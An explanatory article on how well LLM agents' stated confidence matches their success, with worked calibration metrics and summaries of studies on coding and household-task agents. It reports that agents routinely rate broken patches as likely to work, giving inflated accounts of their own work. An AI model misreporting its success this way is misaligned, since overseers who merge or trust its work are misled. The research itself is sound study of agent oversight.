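# Calibration, stopping and reviewability of decisions made by LLM agents

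## What an LLM agent is and what its confidence refers to

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. At every turn it can act, ask for help, try again or stop, so the quality of its work depends partly on how well it estimates its chances of being right.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that shows an error page to people who log in through a company account. The agent reads the error log, finds a function that fails when an account has no email address, and changes two lines. The existing tests pass. The agent could now edit a second function that uses the same code, or write a new test that reproduces the error. It could also ask the developer what should happen to an account without an email address, since the bug report leaves this open.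 Or it could declare the work done. Each choice rests on an estimate, explicit or not, of the chance that the two-line change is right. Underestimating that chance leads to needless testing or an interruption for the developer, while an agent that overestimates it may stop with the login page still broken and nobody checking it.

### The loop and what ends it

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just LLMs that use tools in a loop based on feedback from their environment. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. In an agent, the model rather than the programmer decides when to test and when to finish.

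A trajectory is the record of one attempt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), a starting state followed by alternating actions a and observations o up to the last step T. An action may be a file edit, a shell command, a web search or a message to a person. The model can also write text for its own later use. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a prompting style that combines reasoning with acting, calls such text a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. If the login agent writes that its fix looks correct, that sentence joins its history but gives it no new evidence, whereas running a test would.

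Several things can end the loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. In the simplest case, Claude stops when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. A user can instead set a goal, such as a web page score of at least 90 within five tries. Each time Claude tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks whether the goal is met and, if not, sends Claude back to work, up to the cap on turns. This evaluator is a verifier, meaning a test, program or model that judges whether a result is acceptable.

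Limits set from outside the agent apply regardless of the state of the task. The conditions in *Loop Control*, from the documentation of the AI SDK programming toolkit, include a maximum number of steps, a call to a particular tool, and a condition that never triggers, which lets the loop run until the agent finishes by itself. Docker's *Budget* documents ceilings on money, tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) and working time, none of which applies unless the user declares it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, from the manual of its evaluation software Inspect, justifies such ceilings on the grounds that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing. Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, nearly always as incorrect.

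These endings carry different information. When the model stops by itself, that is an implicit claim that the work is done or that the model can go no further. An evaluator's approval is a second opinion and is only as good as the evaluator. When a run hits its cost limit, we know that the budget ran out, but the patch on disk may be nearly right or far from it.

### Which decisions are consequential

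Most choices in a trajectory matter little. If the login agent opens the wrong file, it loses a few seconds. A decision is consequential when an error would waste a lot of time or money, be impossible to undo, or affect people who had no part in the task.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that even a long task that goes well uses resources and takes time that could have been spent on something else, so an agent should know when not to start. In some settings, failure itself does damage. Their example is an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack, where one failed action can expose the whole operation.

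Whether an action can be undone is separate from how likely it is to be wrong. Lin and colleagues contrast opening an incorrect file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, any rule based only on probability will treat them the same, even though the agent can close the file but cannot recall the email. The email also reaches a third party who never agreed to deal with an agent.

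How often agents face such choices is only partly known. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API, in settings from email triage to cyber espionage. According to a news summary of the study, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages to external recipients. But because runs are long, even a low rate per action can make an irreversible action likely within a run. If one action in 200 were irreversible (an invented figure) and such actions occurred at random, a run of 200 actions would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

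### Where a confidence figure comes from

A user or program can get a confidence figure directly by asking the model for one, such as the probability from 0 to 100 that its patch is correct. This takes only a few extra words of output and works with any model, including those available only through a closed commercial interface. Lin and colleagues note that the figure shifts with the wording of the prompt and that models favour high, round numbers. The figure is also generated text like any other, and it can match the success rate on average while revealing little about the computation behind a particular answer.

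A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can also be used to estimate its confidence in an answer. The probability of one wording is an imperfect measure, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer and the probability is split between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing a model a question and a proposed answer, offering the options (A) True and (B) False, and recording the probability of (A), which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and close to 50%. They improved with examples, and improved again on short-answer tasks when the model also saw several of its own attempts at the same question, though this helped less with code and long mathematical solutions. The method requires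 access to the token probabilities, which an outside user may not have.

The third source is agreement among repeated samples. If a model is asked the same question ten times and gives the same answer in seven runs, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. For a whole trajectory, this means making ten full attempts at the task, and someone must also decide when two attempts agree. Ten patches for the login bug may differ in every line and behave identically. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with databases, where different queries can return the same result and identical calls can return different results once the environment has changed. Agreement also fails to expose a shared misconception, because ten runs that all have it agree perfectly.

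The three methods can produce three different numbers for the same patch even when all of them work correctly, because they do not all measure the same thing.

### What the confidence is about

A confidence of 85% means nothing until it has an event attached, and in agent work at least four events compete for the place.

| Event | In the login example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This step is correct | The edit to the function does what it should | A check on that one step, often unavailable |
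| This answer is correct | The finished patch fixes the bug | Adequate tests of that patch |
| This attempt will succeed | The run in progress will end in a working patch before its limit | The outcome of that run |
| An agent of this kind will succeed on this task | Another run of the same model on the same bug would produce a working patch | The share of successes over many runs |

High confidence in each step does not justify high confidence in the whole attempt. Lin and colleagues give a simple example in which an attempt has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real steps depend on one another, and real agents often repair failed steps, so the true figure may be very different. A step can also be "correct" in two senses: it reached its local goal, or it left the task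 still winnable. A clean edit to the wrong function is correct in the first sense, but may be incorrect in the second if the error can no longer be fixed. The second sense is closer to what a user cares about, but nobody can observe it during the run.

P(True) expresses confidence in a finished answer. Confidence in an attempt must also account for what is still to come, including mistakes the agent has yet to make and its chance of catching them. Barkan and colleagues asked models for this kind of estimate after each tool call, as the probability of eventual success within a budget of 70 calls. The probability depends on the budget, so it should be lower if the same agent has only ten calls to fix the same bug.

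The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because their values are the same before work begins. If a model fixes a given bug in 20 out of 30 runs, 0.67 is the right confidence both for the next run and for the model in general on that bug. If the next run then deletes a file it needs and cannot restore, its chance of success drops to almost zero, but the figure for the model on this bug is still 0.67.

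### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Kadavath and colleagues also studied a model's confidence before it has produced an answer. They called this P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and defined it as the probability that the model's sampled answer to a given question will be correct. They measured the true value as the share of correct answers among 30 samples per question. They tried asking the model to state its estimate in words, as a percentage in steps of ten, but saw no major gains in early experiments. Instead, they trained an additional output on the model to produce the number.

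P(IK) estimates how likely a model is to answer correctly, which doesn't always require knowledge. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. The estimate also might not reflect self-knowledge, since the model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. The researchers tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability with different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. That is some evidence of self-knowledge, though they describe the generalization as only partial.

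Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried the idea over to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

Here t is the task, M the underlying model, and I the information state, meaning everything available when someone asks for the estimate. The event is now the outcome of a series of edits, commands and test runs rather than the recall of a fact. Conditioning on I makes explicit that the right estimate changes over time. Before the work starts, I contains the bug report and the code. Midway it also contains a partial trajectory, and at the end a proposed patch.

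The paper opens with a bug fix of this sort. The estimated chance of success was 72% before any work, 78% partway through, 92% on review of the finished patch, and 85% from a reviewer told to look for faults. The patch failed. One failure proves little, since about 28 in every hundred tasks given a 72% chance should fail even if the forecasts are well calibrated, so the researchers went on to test 100 tasks. The estimates came from separate agents that ran on the same model as the agent doing the repair, with different prompts and read-only access. The "I" in P(IS) therefore refers loosely to agents of the same kind, and P(IS) in this form does not require a running agent to inspect itself.

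### Calibration, and the uncertainty that information can remove

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate among the cases that received it. For example, a weather forecaster's 70% is calibrated if it rains on 70 of the 100 days given that forecast. Calibration curves and summary scores measure how close the match is. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

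A calibrated confidence figure also doesn't show why the agent is uncertain. Suppose the login fix works with probability 0.9 if the server runs the new version of a library and 0.1 if it runs the old one, and the agent considers the two versions equally likely. Its confidence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It should also be 0.5 for a fix to another bug, if that fix depends on a remote service that fails at random half the time. In the library case, the agent can run one command to check the version and then update its confidence to 0.9 or 0.1, but in the remote service case, reading more won't reduce the uncertainty.

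The technical names are epistemic uncertainty, for what more information would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, for what remains. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, separates them:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty left once the unknown is known + uncertainty that learning it removes

Both bugs start with 1 bit of uncertainty, the entropy of a fair coin. It splits into 0.47 and 0.53 bits for the library bug, and into 1 and 0 bits for the remote service. Lin and colleagues give the same identity with the model's parameters as the unknown, and explain why it is hard to apply to a deployed LLM. The model has a single fixed set of parameters, so there are no alternatives to compare, and all the uncertainty counts as irremovable, including what comes from ignorance.

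For an agent, the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which actions it can still take within its budget. Lin and colleagues classify an ambiguous request as aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty, yet one question to the developer may resolve it. Querying an unreliable service twice can similarly reduce the uncertainty caused by noise in its replies. A confidence of 50% alone does not indicate whether the agent should look something up, ask, or accept the odds.

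The login agent has to make that choice with whatever confidence it has. Does that confidence match how often such agents succeed? Does it determine what the agent does, including when it stops? Can someone who did not observe the decision check it afterwards?

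## How calibration is measured over multi-step tasks

Measuring calibration requires a set of decisions, a stated probability of success for each, and the outcomes. Let c be the stated confidence and Y the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent's confidence is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that it states, as with the weather forecaster's 70%.

Suppose a coding agent submits 100 patches and gives a probability that each one works. It states 0.9 for 60 patches, of which 36 work, and 0.6 for the other 40, of which 16 work. The success rates are 60% and 40%, so the agent is overconfident in both groups.

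### The curve and the scores

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed success rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent has points at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. A good plot also shows how many decisions each point represents, since a point based on only three decisions can land far from the diagonal by chance.

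The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the share of decisions at each point:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |s_g − c_g|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of (n_g / N) × |c_g − s_g| over all groups, where group g contains n_g of the N decisions and has average stated confidence c_g and success rate s_g. For the 100 patches, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the stated figures are off by 26 percentage points on average. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident agent could have the same ECE.

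The Brier score is calculated without grouping decisions. It is the average of (c − Y)² over all decisions, and lower is better. A patch given 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it works and 0.81 if it fails. The score for the whole set is (36 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.16 + 24 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.31. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. For example, if a patch has a 0.6 chance of working, stating 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.33, while stating 0.6 gives 0.24.

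Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition by Murphy from 1973 that splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and success rate, which here is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.070. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate of 0.52, which here is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate and is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. The total is 0.070 − 0.0096 + 0.2496 = 0.31. The agent's overconfidence adds 0.070 to this total, while its ability to tell better patches from worse ones subtracts only 0.0096.

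AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch had a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the figures, not their values. There are 52 × 48 = 2,496 pairs of one working and one failed patch. The working patch had 0.9 and the failed one 0.6 in 864 pairs, and the two were tied in 1,248. The AUROC is (864 + 1,248 / 2) / 2,496, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

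Other confidence figures for the same 100 patches show how the measures come apart:

| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the agent stated | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, corrected to the success rates | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.52 for every patch | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the agent, but it is no more useful than the daily 30% forecast of rain. A developer can use the agent's figures to decide which patches to check first, although they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Correcting the figures with outcomes from comparable past cases removes the calibration error without changing the ranking.

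### Bins and small samples

When an agent states only a few round figures, an evaluator can treat each one as its own group, as above. When the figures vary more, the evaluator has to sort them into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and compare averages within each bin.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose 32 of the 40 patches given 0.6 had worked, so that the agent was underconfident there by 0.2 and still overconfident at 0.9 by 0.3. The ECE with two groups would again be 0.26. In a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the success rate 0.68, so the ECE would drop to 0.10. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE can never exceed the true ECE when both refer to the full population. It gives an example with two bins where the binned error is close to zero and the true error is 1/2.

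Sampling error tends to push the ECE estimate up. If a perfectly calibrated agent states 0.7 for ten decisions, six or eight successes are almost as likely as seven, and the success rate will miss 0.7 by 0.11 on average. With 1,000 decisions the average miss is about 0.01. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance deviations accumulate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate overstates the binned error for this reason, and that the size of the overstatement can differ between models, which distorts comparisons.

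Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each. When *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) goes from five bins to ten in a toy example with nine cases, half the bins are empty and two hold a single case. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated data with a known true error and found that binned estimates could be too high or too low. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, but they still require choosing how many to use.

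According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of ECE without assumptions about the data. If each confidence value occurs only once, for example, we can estimate the success rate at that value only by assuming that nearby values have similar rates.

On the 100 patches, a calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone. An ECE of 0.26 is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence, but an ECE of 0.05 on so few decisions would be little evidence of miscalibration.

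### Steps of one run share an outcome

So far each confidence figure had its own outcome, but an agent that reports its chance of eventual success at every step produces many figures for each outcome. Ten runs of 50 steps yield 500 figures and only ten outcomes, each shared by 50 figures. If half the runs succeed, an analyst who treats all 500 figures as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.02 for the success rate, instead of the 0.16 that is correct for ten runs.

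Lin and colleagues therefore resample whole trajectories. They repeatedly draw runs at random with replacement, recompute the score, and use the spread of the scores as the interval. Runs at the same task also share its difficulty, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) resamples whole tasks when testing a live agent.

Calculating the score over steps also gives long runs more weight, because they contribute more steps. Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. The model succeeded in 20.1% of runs, but failed runs were much longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful ones. The ECE was 0.42 over all steps and 0.28 over the first three, although mean confidence was 0.48 in both cases. Most of that difference comes from which steps are included. Lin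 and colleagues suggest also reporting a version of the score that weights every run equally.

Pooling forecasts from all steps can hide calibration errors that change direction during a run. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, in at most six steps each. At every step the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) over 954 forecasts was 0.125. But the average forecast went steadily from 0.17 below the success rate at the first step to 0.32 above it at step six, which only 15 runs reached. Remapping the forecasts to the success rates in the pooled data cut the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence essentially unchanged. The researchers recommend reporting the signed gap between the average forecast and the success rate at each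 step, along with the number of runs.

### Why multiplying step confidences punishes length

If an agent reports confidence in each step instead, a common estimate of the chance that the whole run succeeds is the product of those confidences. At 0.95 per step, the product is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 after five steps and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 after 30. As in the earlier example of 50 steps at 0.99, this estimate holds only if the steps are independent and the agent cannot repair a failed one.

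Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show that when steps are dependent, multiplying their confidences can give the wrong probability of success for the whole run, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at each step. In their example, an agent takes two steps and states a confidence of 0.5 for each, so the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds.

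Their ALFWorld runs resembled the case in which correct steps tend to occur in the same episodes. In 512 episodes with Qwen3.5-9B, they counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen an expert planner's remaining plan. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without an incorrect step in 62% of cases. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

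The product of an agent's confidence in each step can be too low because the steps depend on one another, or too high because the agent is overconfident in each step. Lin and colleagues also gave a model chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 per question, but rose to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain when the confidences were multiplied.

### A study in which random numbers flagged failures

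A product of per-step confidences may have a high AUROC even if it is badly calibrated. If failing runs take more steps, their products will be lower regardless of what the agent knows. Matsnev (2026) tested for this effect of run length in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a study of when agents should ask the user for missing details.

The study compared three prompts on five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. With the simplest prompt, the agent stated its confidence after each action but did not see its earlier figures again. Another prompt kept those figures and their explanations in the agent's history. With Matsnev's own prompt, the agent also rated how incomplete the user's request was, from 0 to 1, and was told to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. This rating is meant to distinguish vague requests from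 hard tasks.

The agents worked on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and REAL, which simulates 11 real websites. Matsnev made two further benchmarks by removing details from half of the WebShop and ALFWorld tasks. For instance, a request for a black leather item became one that named only the product and price. If the agent asked about such a task, it received the full request. Matsnev ran each combination of model, prompt and benchmark once on each of 100 tasks.

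Matsnev scored the questions with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most incomplete requests and seldom about complete ones. On the altered ALFWorld household tasks, average F1 was 73% higher with the new prompt than with the simplest prompt, and 36% higher than with the one that kept confidence in the history. The new prompt had the highest F1 for every model on the altered shopping tasks and for four of five on the household tasks, where DeepSeek did better with the simplest prompt. Some gains were small in absolute terms, and GPT-5.1 with the new prompt still asked about only one in ten incomplete shopping requests. The missing details were artificial, and Matsnev calls for tests with naturally occurring ambiguity.

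Average task success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% and then 27.0% with more complex ones. Matsnev attributes this to the extra demands on the agent's reasoning. But with at most 2,500 runs per prompt, each 0.8-point drop is smaller than its standard error if the runs are independent, so it could be due to chance.

The calibration curves lay below the diagonal for every model, prompt and benchmark. For GPT-5.1, with confidence taken from the last step, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Confidence sometimes separated successes from failures well even when it was poorly calibrated. With the simplest prompt on WebShop, GPT-5.1 had an ECE of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.86. But on REAL, the same model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance.

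Matsnev then replaced GPT-5.1's confidence at each step with a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied these over the trajectory, averaging the results over 50 repetitions. Another substitute score was simply 1 divided by the number of steps. These are the AUROC values for runs with the simplest prompt:

| Score for the run | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
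| Product of random numbers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

On ALFWorld, multiplying together a random number between 0 and 1 for each step separated successful runs from failed ones as well as the agent's own confidence did. The product shrinks as a run gets longer, averaging about 0.001 after ten steps and about one in a billion after 30. Failed ALFWorld runs were systematically longer, so almost any numbers below 1 would have ranked the runs well. The effect was weaker on WebShop and nearly absent on REAL.

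The paper's published results do not appear to match its formula. The formula takes the T-th root of the product over T steps, which would remove most of the effect of length. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the result would settle near 0.37 in long runs. However, the published ECE for the random scores on ALFWorld is 0.565 at a success rate of 57.5%, and we would expect the two to be this close if nearly all scores were close to zero. The results therefore appear to come from a plain product, without the root.

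Anyone deciding whether to interrupt a run also doesn't know how long it will end up being. In the HotpotQA test by Lin and colleagues, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A predictor that used the final length had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for one that used only the number of steps so far. The number of steps so far is the fair baseline for a confidence signal meant for use during a run.

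### Four ways to compare steps

An agent's confidence at a given step can rank runs correctly because some tasks are easier than others, because of the step's position in the episode, or because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these explanations with four versions of AUROC, devised to find out how training on episode outcomes changes an agent. All four count a step as a success if its run eventually succeeded, but they differ in which steps they compare. The last column gives the results over all steps for the 7B model on 128 ALFWorld tasks, before this training.

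| Comparison | Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Difficulty, position, foresight | 0.74 |
| Between-task | The same, but each step receives the average confidence for its task | Difficulty | 0.88 |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed runs at the same task | Position, foresight | 0.65 |
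| Within-task at equal depth | Steps with the same number in successful and failed runs at the same task | Foresight | 0.63 |

In the between-task version, all steps of one task have the same score, so comparisons within a task are ties and only differences between tasks are informative. The within-task versions keep the task fixed, so they can use only tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Only 20 of the 128 tasks in this test met that condition.

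To measure the effect of position, Hathidara scored every step by its step number alone, ranking earlier steps higher. This rule reached a pooled AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the 0.74 for the agent's confidence, because late steps come mostly from long, failing runs. It also did better in the within-task comparison, with 0.75 against 0.65. Over the first three steps, however, the rule's pooled AUROC fell to 0.50, while the agent's confidence still reached 0.69.

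When attempts are compared at the same step, the step number can't help distinguish them. The agent's 0.63 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72) is therefore evidence that it has some ability to tell a promising attempt from a failing one. The comparison includes late steps, when the agent may only have noticed that it hasn't found the mug yet. Noticing this is useful for deciding whether to continue, but it isn't the same as knowing at the outset that the attempt will fail.

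A signal's practical use depends on whether it distinguishes well between tasks or between attempts at the same task. An agent that ranks tasks well can help a user decide, before work begins, which ones to hand over to a person. The user needs the within-task signal to decide whether to abandon one attempt and start another at the same task. Matsnev's design has only one run per task for each model and prompt, so it cannot separate these two abilities.

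### What a curve cannot show

A calibration curve describes groups of decisions, so it cannot show whether any single decision was right. Of the 60 patches given a confidence of 0.9, 24 failed. Submitting a patch that failed may still have been reasonable on the evidence the agent had, and submitting one that worked may have been careless if a one-minute test was available and a failure would have taken down the login page. Judging the choice requires knowing what another action would have led to, which counterfactual replay is meant to estimate.

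The curve also does not show whether the agent acted on its confidence. One agent might submit all 100 patches, while another submits those with a confidence of 0.9 and asks a developer to review those with 0.6. If an evaluator tests every patch as the agent first wrote it, the two agents have identical curves. If the evaluator sees outcomes only for patches submitted without review, the second agent's curve loses its point at 0.6, and its ECE rises from 0.26 to 0.30 although it behaved more carefully. Lin and colleagues therefore advise that, when measuring calibration, evaluators switch off any rule that uses confidence to stop or interrupt the agent, or else correct for the cases the rule removes.

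## Whether agents' stated confidence matches their success

Agents usually state a higher chance of success than their results justify, and their estimates only weakly distinguish successes from failures. The size of the gap depends on the model, the task and when the agent is asked. Adjusting the estimates to fit past outcomes can close most of the average gap, but it is harder to get an agent to recognise which of its attempts will fail.

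### One hundred software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, and one attempt can take 15 minutes. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents on the same model estimated their chance of success.

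The estimating agents stated their confidence before the work began, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and when reviewing the finished patch. They could search files and version history but not run tests. The researchers also repeated the final review with a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
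| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates for finished patches were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Success here means passing the benchmark's tests, so a test that wrongly rejects a good patch would make the agents look more overconfident than they are. Such errors would have to be very common to explain gaps of this size.

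The estimates were also too high more often than too low. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%. A team that merged patches without human review whenever the agent was confident would therefore merge many broken ones.

Most of the AUROC values, which measure how well the agents' confidence ranks successes above failures, are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For GPT, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for estimates of the finished patch. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Better ranking would make the overconfidence matter less, because a team could review the lowest-ranked patches first. The study has only 22 to 35 successes per model, which is enough to establish the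 overconfidence but too few to measure the ranking precisely.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch, though none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. In one task on a dark-mode setting in the qutebrowser web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of an internal name that the fix would need. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

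### Doubt that carries no information

The agents' average stated confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. An operator might hope to use such a drop as a signal to stop a run or call for help.

However, confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within about five points. Claude's drop was slightly larger in successful runs, at 46 points, compared with 38 in failed runs. A rule that stopped Claude's runs once confidence fell below some level would have stopped successful and failed runs at almost the same rate. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but the link between the size of its confidence drop and the outcome was too weak to rule out chance.

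GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC was 0.53 at both. Its estimates had moved closer to the true success rate, but they were no better at predicting which runs would succeed. The calibration scores alone would not have shown this lack of improvement.

### Asking for bugs first

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs lowered the average estimate in all three models. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the final review fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The search took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

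The reviewer looking for bugs sometimes found real faults. One failed patch was meant to add a missing identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

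But a lower ECE doesn't prove that the reviews generally got better at telling working patches from broken ones. When most patches fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate also improves calibration. Suppose a working patch gets 80% and a broken one 70%. Subtracting ten points from both leaves the gap at 10 points. A prompt that takes five points off the working patch and 18 off the broken one widens the gap to 23 points, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

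Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the size of the drop for working and broken patches.

| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for broken patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompt had the same effect on both kinds of patch. For GPT, the bug search lowered the estimates for working and broken patches by almost the same amount. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for broken patches more, and AUROC rose, which suggests that the search added information. Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05, so this needs a larger test.

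A flat deduction doesn't require a second review, because simple arithmetic can do the same. Platt scaling passes each stated confidence c through an S-shaped curve,

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·c + b))

where q is the corrected confidence and a and b are two numbers fitted to past outcomes. Take the earlier example of 100 patches, where 60% of those given 0.9 worked and 40% of those given 0.6. Setting a = 2.70 and b = −2.03 turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4. A new patch with a stated confidence of 0.8 would get 0.53. As long as a is positive, the order of the patches stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

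For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews lowered the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. This supports the view that the bug-search prompt gave GPT nothing that a correction formula could not. However, the 0.01 is probably too low. With an AUROC of only 0.58, the fitted curve must be nearly flat, moving almost every estimate close to the 35% success rate. Such a curve matches the average by construction if it is fitted and tested on the same tasks, and the paper doesn't report a separate test set.

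The models were also usually wrong when they agreed. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed (counting estimates above 50% as a yes) in 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed in 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

### Estimates in advance and after failure

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on tasks they had not yet attempted, so the models could not be misled by how good a finished patch looked, as an agent reviewing one might be. Their first experiment used the 1,140 short Python problems of BigCodeBench and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. All the models still overestimated how many problems they would solve, though most ranked the problems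 by likelihood of success better than chance.

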